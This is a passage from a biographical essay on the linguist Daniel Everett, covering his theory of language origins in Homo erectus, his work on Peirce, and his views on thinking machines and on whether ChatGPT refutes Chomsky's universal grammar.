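He takes his account of how this happened from the theory of signs of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An index has a physical connection to what it stands for, as a footprint has to an animal. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. A symbol, such as the word "dog", has its meaning only by convention. In the book, early humans progressed from indexes to icons to symbols and then combined symbols into grammar, with gestures and intonation to pick out what mattered. (In the 2021 paper, icons come before indexes. This makes little difference, since other animals respond to both.)

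Everett distinguishes three stages of grammar, which Barham and Everett illustrate as follows:

| Stage | What the grammar allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Words in a row | John came in the room. John sat. John slept. |
| G2 | Phrases within a sentence, but no recursion | John entered the room by the garden. John slept. |
| G3 | Recursion | John came in the room, sat, and slept. |

Everett considers a G1 language a full language and argues that *Homo erectus* had at least a G1 language. Barham and Everett name Pirahã as a living example. This is a stronger claim than the one Everett defended in 2009, because a G1 sentence contains no smaller phrases, whereas both sides in the 2009 dispute discussed Pirahã phrases such as "Kó'oí's son".

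The evidence is indirect and includes tools, the layout of settlements, and above all sea crossings. Archaeologists have found stone tools about a million years old on Flores, an Indonesian island that had no land bridge even when sea levels were lowest. Harry Ritchie, who reviewed the book for the *Spectator*, found this part startling. In his summary, at least fifty people must have crossed together to found a lasting community, and people who could organise that could surely talk. He was less impressed by a phallus-shaped fossil from Morocco that the book discusses as a possible early symbol. He has a point under Peirce's definitions, because a sign that resembles its object is an icon rather than a symbol.

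Everett also warns against reading too much into the lack of other traces. He says that if all eighty or so remaining speakers of Banawá died tomorrow, their baskets, blowguns and necklaces would rot, and an archaeologist 100,000 years from now would find even less sign of language than *Homo erectus* has left. The warning is fair, but it only shows that *Homo erectus* could have had language.

The main rival view, held by Chomsky and his colleagues, is that language appeared suddenly in *Homo sapiens*, when a small genetic change made recursion possible. Everett dates this proposed change to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago.

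An essay in The New York Review of Books about Steven Mithen's *The Language Puzzle* sets out the archaeological case for a late origin of language. The first convincing signs of symbolic thought, such as abstract engravings and body ornaments, are about 100,000 years old. The essay also argues that language could not have developed in stages because, like an arch, it is useless until it is complete. Everett's G1 is an answer to this argument, since even an instruction as simple as "hit there" would help somebody learning to make a stone tool.

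The reviewer also thinks that people, perhaps children, invented language after their brains were ready for it. So some supporters of a late and sudden origin agree with Everett that language was an invention. They disagree with him about when it was invented and whether anything simpler than modern language should count as language.

### Boats and handaxes

Rudolf Botha, a linguist in South Africa, has published the most careful criticism of the sea-crossing argument. Botha (2024), in *Did Homo erectus Have Language?*, breaks it into six claims, each of which depends on the one before:

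1. The worked stones on Flores are tools.
2. The oldest are about a million years old.
3. *Homo erectus* made them.
4. *Homo erectus* crossed open sea to get there.
5. To do so, they built boats or rafts and navigated.
6. Building and navigating required language.

Botha accepts that *Homo erectus* crossed the sea to Flores but rejects the claim about boats. Nobody has found remains of a boat, though wood and bamboo were unlikely to last. Several archaeologists think it more likely that a cyclone or tsunami swept a few individuals out to sea on a mat of vegetation. In his preface, Everett describes *Homo erectus* sailing almost two hundred miles across open ocean, but the gap that isolated Flores may have been as little as 19 kilometres.

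Robert Bednarik has built bamboo rafts with the kinds of tools *Homo erectus* had and sailed them across such straits. This shows that the tools were good enough, but his crews were modern humans who could talk.

Barham and Everett's best argument is that a deliberate voyage explains the settlement more simply, since an accident would have had to deliver enough men and women to found a population. But Botha notes that they never explain what makes their account simpler, and that the modelling study they cite supports accidental arrival. He concludes only that the crossings are poor evidence for language in *Homo erectus*, not that the species lacked it.

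The 2021 paper relies more on stone tools, which are far more common than signs of sea travel. Barham and Everett define language as communication based on symbols and argue that handaxes were symbols. Toolmakers made some handaxes symmetrical 1.7 million years ago, and the practice became widespread from about 1.2 million years ago. They chose among several equally good ways of preparing the stone and stored finished tools for later use. Barham and Everett take this as evidence of social conventions and of thought about things that were not present.

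As they acknowledge, other archaeologists explain the shapes by resharpening, the type of stone, a built-in liking for symmetry or even genes. Kuipers (2022), in *The problem with symbolic behaviour*, objects more generally that a symbol depends entirely on its social context, which nobody can reconstruct for the Palaeolithic. Conventions may not require language, since chimpanzee groups have their own traditions of tool use, which the young learn from others.

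The definition of language is also a problem, because Barham and Everett call symbols sufficient for language but count the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as symbols. To exclude these calls, they add that humans can combine symbols into a potentially infinite number of new messages. This brings grammar into a definition that was supposed to do without it. The 2021 paper makes a reasonable case that *Homo erectus* taught and planned, but its case that the species had language depends heavily on how language is defined.

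### *The Grammar of Happiness* and *The Kingdom of Speech*

Everett also became better known through other people's work. The documentary *The Grammar of Happiness* (2012) is about his life with the Pirahã and his quarrel with Chomsky's followers, and his CV mentions a London play about his work.

The novelist and journalist Tom Wolfe made Everett a main figure in *The Kingdom of Speech* (2016), which describes two conflicts in the history of science, one between Alfred Russel Wallace and Charles Darwin and the other between Everett and Chomsky. Wolfe favoured the fieldworkers, Wallace and Everett, over the famous theorists. He had earlier called Everett's research among the Pirahã the most important anthropological fieldwork "ever undertaken", and Enfield thought this praise might put anthropologists off opening the 2012 book.

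Everett responded in January 2017 with "Chomsky, Wolfe and Me", an essay in the online magazine *Aeon*. In his CV, he is careful to describe the controversies in the book as what Wolfe "labels as" two of the most important in science. But he borrowed Wolfe's title for the last words of *How Language Began*, which place modern humans "in the Kingdom of Speech".

Wolfe's pairing works better as drama than as a guide to the theories. Wallace came to believe that natural selection could not explain the human mind. Barham and Everett side with Darwin on this question and place Chomsky with Wallace.

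## Bentley University, and his statements on thinking machines

Everett published three of these four books while he was an administrator. He was dean of arts and sciences at Bentley, a university near Boston that mainly teaches business, from 2010 to 2018. From 2016 to 2017 he was also interim co-provost and vice president for academic affairs.

As dean, he argued for combining the liberal arts with business education. He called the combination "educational fusion". In 2011 he wrote three articles about higher education, including "The Broccoli of Higher Ed". In 2013 he and Gordon Hardy edited a book on the subject, *Shaping the Future of Business Education*.

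Since 2018, Everett has been a professor in the departments of sociology and global studies. The *About* page on his website still listed this position in August 2026. His CV lists $224,000 in research grants from the Kawaja family between 2022 and 2025.

On 8 June 2023 MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences held a one-day symposium in Everett's honour. The linguistics department, where he had once worked next door to Chomsky, did not host it. Edward Gibson organised the symposium, and Gibson and Poliak (2024) edited the 15-article tribute volume that followed, *From fieldwork to linguistic theory*. On its page for the book, the publisher says Everett "debunked" his opponents' claims about recursion, which overstates the evidence. Gibson's own chapter is subtitled "The irrelevance of recursion to theories of language". If he is right, the long argument over Pirahã embedding mattered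 less than either side thought.

### Peirce, signs and inference

Everett's main subject since about 2018 has been Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), whose types of sign he had used in *How Language Began*. Peirce had degrees in chemistry, worked for the US Coast Survey for 31 years, and helped to found modern logic and the philosophy called pragmatism. He held a university post for only four years and died in poverty. In a 2024 episode of the podcast History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, *Interview with Dan Everett on C.S. Peirce and Peircean linguistics*, Everett recalls that he first heard of Peirce from Chomsky, who called Peirce his favourite philosopher.

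Most linguists treat a word as a form paired with a meaning, but Peirce's signs have three parts. The word "tree" has a physical form, an object (the thing that grows), and an interpretant, which is a further sign that interprets the first, such as the paraphrase "tall plant with a trunk". The paraphrase also consists of signs, which need interpretants of their own, and so on without end. Everett concludes that interpretation is recursive whether or not a language's grammar is.

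People get from one sign to the next by inference. Everett (2026) illustrates this in a draft paper, *Frege's Error?*, with a shopping trip to a market in Mitla, Mexico, in 1976, when he spoke poor Spanish and no Zapotec. He pointed at what he wanted. The vendor put it on the scale, he took out his wallet, she wrote down a number, and he paid it.

Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, if a foreigner at the market is pointing at a lettuce, one might guess that he wants it. Deduction means working out what must follow from the premises. If everyone who takes a lettuce has to pay, and he is taking one, he has to pay. Induction means generalising from cases, as when a shopper who has seen three vendors weigh their vegetables expects the fourth to do the same.

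Everett treats the episode as proof that neither communication nor thought requires grammar. It shows that people can communicate without a shared grammar, but a market is one of the easiest places to do so because the goods are in plain view and both parties already know what buying is. (Everett remarks that the Amazonian hunter-gatherers he worked with do not.) He could hardly have used pointing to complain that lettuce he bought the week before had spoiled by the evening. Both people also had a language of their own, so the episode is little evidence about thought without language.

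He is really criticizing compositionality, the principle that the meanings of a sentence's parts, and the way they combine, fix the meaning of the whole. Linguists usually credit it to the logician Gottlob Frege. It explains how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Everett accepts it as one kind of inference among several but considers it too weak by itself, because hearers also use the surrounding conversation and their knowledge of the culture. On his account, words and grammar narrow down what the hearer has to infer.

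Many linguists assume that the sentence "Somebody called, but I don't know who" ends with the clause "who called", from which the speaker has deleted the verb. Everett calls this a pseudo-issue, since the hearer can simply infer the rest. That works well enough in English, but German is harder to explain this way. In the German for "He wants to flatter someone, but I don't know whom", the last word has to be *wem*, because the verb for "flatter" requires the dative case, whereas with "praise" it would have to be *wen*. So the unspoken verb determines the form of a spoken word. Everett could answer that hearers infer the verb along with its case, but then they are inferring grammar as well as meaning.

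He also wants to use Peirce's existential graphs, which represent logical statements as diagrams. Writing two statements on one sheet asserts them both, a closed curve around a statement denies it, and a line connecting two statements means that they are about the same individual. This suits Pirahã because the two sentences "John has a brother. This brother has a house" would have the same graph as the single English sentence "John has a brother who has a house", with one line connecting the brother to the owner of the house. Everett says that the graphs can handle whole conversations and calls this a serious advantage, though other theories of meaning, such as Hans Kamp's discourse representation theory, can also track individuals from one sentence to the next.

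This theory does not yet replace an inborn grammar, because it explains how people interpret what they hear, whereas universal grammar is supposed to explain how children learn to speak. Inference may also depend on something inborn, since any set of facts fits endless hypotheses. Peirce himself thought that people guess right as often as they do because they have an instinct for it. Chomsky took up abduction for this reason, to argue that the mind must limit in advance which grammars a child will consider. Everett can say that the instinct is general and not specific to language. He and his critics had reached the same disagreement over recursion.

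Everett means to work this out in two books, which he planned in 2018 as a four-year project. One is a biography of about 200,000 words for Princeton University Press, and the other is *Peircean Linguistics*, about half as long, for Oxford. Neither had come out by December 2025, when his CV described the biography as in revision and *Peircean Linguistics* as in progress. A Portuguese book on Peirce, *O Juggernaut Americano*, appeared in Brazil in 2024.

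### The 2015 essay on machines that think

The website Edge used to ask a large number of scientists and writers one question a year. In 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?", and Everett (2015) answered in *A Cultural Context* that machines don't think. He wrote that human thinking emerges from the interaction of the body, the emotions, culture and the whole brain, and suggested that "I burn calories, therefore I am" is no less true than Descartes' original. As evidence he cited research at Potsdam on the body's part in mathematical reasoning and research at Nijmegen on how culture affects people's ability to navigate. On this view, "intelligence" without a body, emotions and a society would be almost unrelated to human intelligence.

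He compared the two to the flight of an Airbus 320 and the flight of an eagle, which obey the same physics but in his view have nothing else in common. The comparison supports only half of his argument, because an Airbus still flies, though differently from an eagle, and nobody calls its flight artificial.

Everett gave two reasons why artificial intelligence is not real intelligence, both taken from the philosopher John Searle. One concerns meaning. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to others. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, yet the man understands none of them. A computer also follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. Everett's own example is a program that translates English into Mandarin without speaking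 either language. Everett heard the argument early because he and Searle shared an office in Brazil for about four months soon after Searle thought of it.

The other reason is what Searle called the background, which Everett identifies with his own dark matter of the mind. Searle's best-known example is the verb "cut". People know from experience that cutting the grass calls for a lawnmower and cutting a cake calls for a knife, though no dictionary spells this out. Everett added that people learn to reason through emotions, bodily sensations and strong social ties, and wrote that "there is no computer with cousins and opinions about them".

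From this he concluded that it was silly to think people could live forever by uploading their memories, since they would have to upload their bodies too, which does follow from his theory. He also dismissed the fear that machines will control people as the religious idea of the soul restated in scientific terms. His theory doesn't justify dismissing that fear, because a machine could do a great deal of damage without a soul, emotions or anything Everett would call thinking.

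Everett allowed that artificial intelligence might become less artificial if engineers recreated bodies, emotions, social roles and values. This concession contradicts Searle. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols. If a body and a social life would help, then computers fail to understand because they lack experience, and Searle's argument about symbols doesn't explain the failure.

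Two of Everett's statements about what computers can do are now plainly wrong, though what he wrote about cousins still stands. He wrote that no computer could learn a human language, "only bits and combinatorics for special purposes", and that for the time being artificial intelligence would be useful for vacuum cleaners, calculators and little robots with trivial conversation. As of 2026, general-purpose language models converse fluently in many languages, write software, prove new theorems and handle the examples about grass and cake without difficulty.

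### ChatGPT as evidence against universal grammar

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Everett told the Tehran Times that it had refuted Chomsky. *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Mirfakhraie, 2023) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had "falsified in the starkest terms" the claim that learning a language requires innate principles of language. The program had no hard-wired grammar but had learned a language from massive data.

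Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, made the argument at length that same month in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which later became a chapter of the tribute volume. A language model starts with random numbers and adjusts them to get better at predicting the next word. Its designers give it no nouns, verbs or phrases, yet it ends up producing grammatical sentences on subjects it has never seen. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for new sentences like Chomsky's famous "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and it produced grammatical nonsense of the same kind. Since the words in such sentences hardly ever occur together, it cannot have been copying common phrases. (He is an ally of Everett's rather than an independent voice. They were both co-authors of the 2016 study of Pirahã stories.)

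Chomsky told Mirfakhraie by email that Everett "simply makes unsubstantiated claims that merit no attention". But he also raised two objections to the argument itself. The lesser one, in his view, is that language models scan astronomical quantities of text, whereas young children master the basics of their language from very little and never encounter some of the evidence they would need. The objection he thought fatal is that the models "do just as well with impossible languages", meaning languages that no child could acquire in the normal way. An example would be a language that makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. He said that a theory that fits what happens and what can't happen equally well explains neither.

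These objections don't quite answer Everett's claim. If innate principles were necessary for learning any language, a single learner without them, such as ChatGPT, would be a counterexample, however much text it was trained on and whatever else it could learn. But Chomsky's theory is about children, and a child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's training data. So Everett refuted a stronger claim than most defenders of universal grammar need to make.

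### Tests with impossible languages

Tests have shown that the claim about impossible languages is too simple. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) altered about a hundred million words of English in various ways and trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words or reversed part of the sentence. In others they moved a verb's ending four words past the verb, so the model had to count. The models learned ordinary English more easily than any of the altered versions, though the gap was large for random shuffling and much smaller for counting. The amount of text was also comparable to what a child hears, which weakens Chomsky's objection about data.

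The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the counting test was unfair. In the ordinary version, the ending came straight after the verb, so the models may have done better on it only because the distance was shorter. A better test would compare a rule that counts words with a rule that depends on phrases, with similar distances in both.

Later experiments with more languages gave mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that GPT-2 could mostly, but not perfectly, tell real languages from their impossible counterparts. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that in most cases it learned the two equally easily. So Chomsky was wrong that language models learn every impossible language just as well as a real one, since a thoroughly scrambled language is harder for them. He may still be right that they lack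 the clear boundary between possible and impossible languages that human learners are supposed to have. The human boundary is partly an assumption, because nobody can test it by raising a child in an impossible language.

The debate continued in 2026. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied to many commentators on their argument that linguists can learn from language models. Both had worked on Kallini's experiments, and Futrell had led the study of Pirahã stories. On the other side, Mandal and Sengupta (2026), in *Beyond Big Data*, argued that biology constrains how humans acquire language and makes them selective about its structure, which restates Chomsky's main objection.

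### Whether his two positions fit together

In 2023 Everett gave up the claim that no computer can learn a human language, but he still held that computers don't understand one. On the History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences podcast a year later, he said that Searle's Chinese room argument was still valid. He restated it in Peirce's terms, saying that the computer in the room does exchange information with the outside world, but "the interpretant is missing".

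He has had plenty of contact with people who build such systems. In 2023 he spoke on "ChatBots and Linguistics" at a gathering on Google's campus, and in 2025 he gave a talk called "Inferential Foundation of Human Language" to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's AI research group at Google. The title of the second talk doesn't suggest that it was about machines. In his abstract for a similarly titled talk at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *The Inferential Foundation of Language*, he says he will present evidence from evolution, fieldwork and the interpretation of sentences. When he appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience in August 2026, the advertised subjects were the Pirahã, his loss of faith, Chomsky and the disappearance of languages. His clearest statements about AI are still those of 2015, 2023 and 2024.

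The statements are consistent if "learn a language" means learning to produce its sentences. ChatGPT could then have learned English grammar without inborn principles and without understanding what its sentences mean. Everett's argument with Chomsky is about grammar, so it doesn't require that understanding.

Everett's claim that ChatGPT has learned language is odd, though, because he credits *Homo erectus* with language for using symbols with hardly any grammar. By his own definition, a machine with perfect grammar and no meaning would have no language. He can call ChatGPT a language learner only by using a definition closer to Chomsky's.

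It is also not obvious that language models lack an interpretant. Everett's own example of one was a paraphrase of "tree", and any current language model can paraphrase the word, and then paraphrase the paraphrase. He could answer that the chain of signs has to connect to the world somewhere, through what Peirce called indexes, and that a program that has only read about trees has never encountered a tree. This is a better argument than Searle's, but it applies less well to models that also work with photographs and sound, and the connection to the world would be a matter of degree.

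The success of language models is also awkward for his claim about culture. In 2015 he expected machines to fail partly because they lacked the dark matter that people get from their culture. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) offers an explanation of why they succeeded: a language contains abstractions that many generations have worked out together, so any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, that takes in enough of it also acquires a compressed model of the world. This explanation fits well with Everett's idea of language as a cultural tool, arguably better than the Chinese room does. But to accept it, he would have to concede that much of the dark matter can be learned from text.
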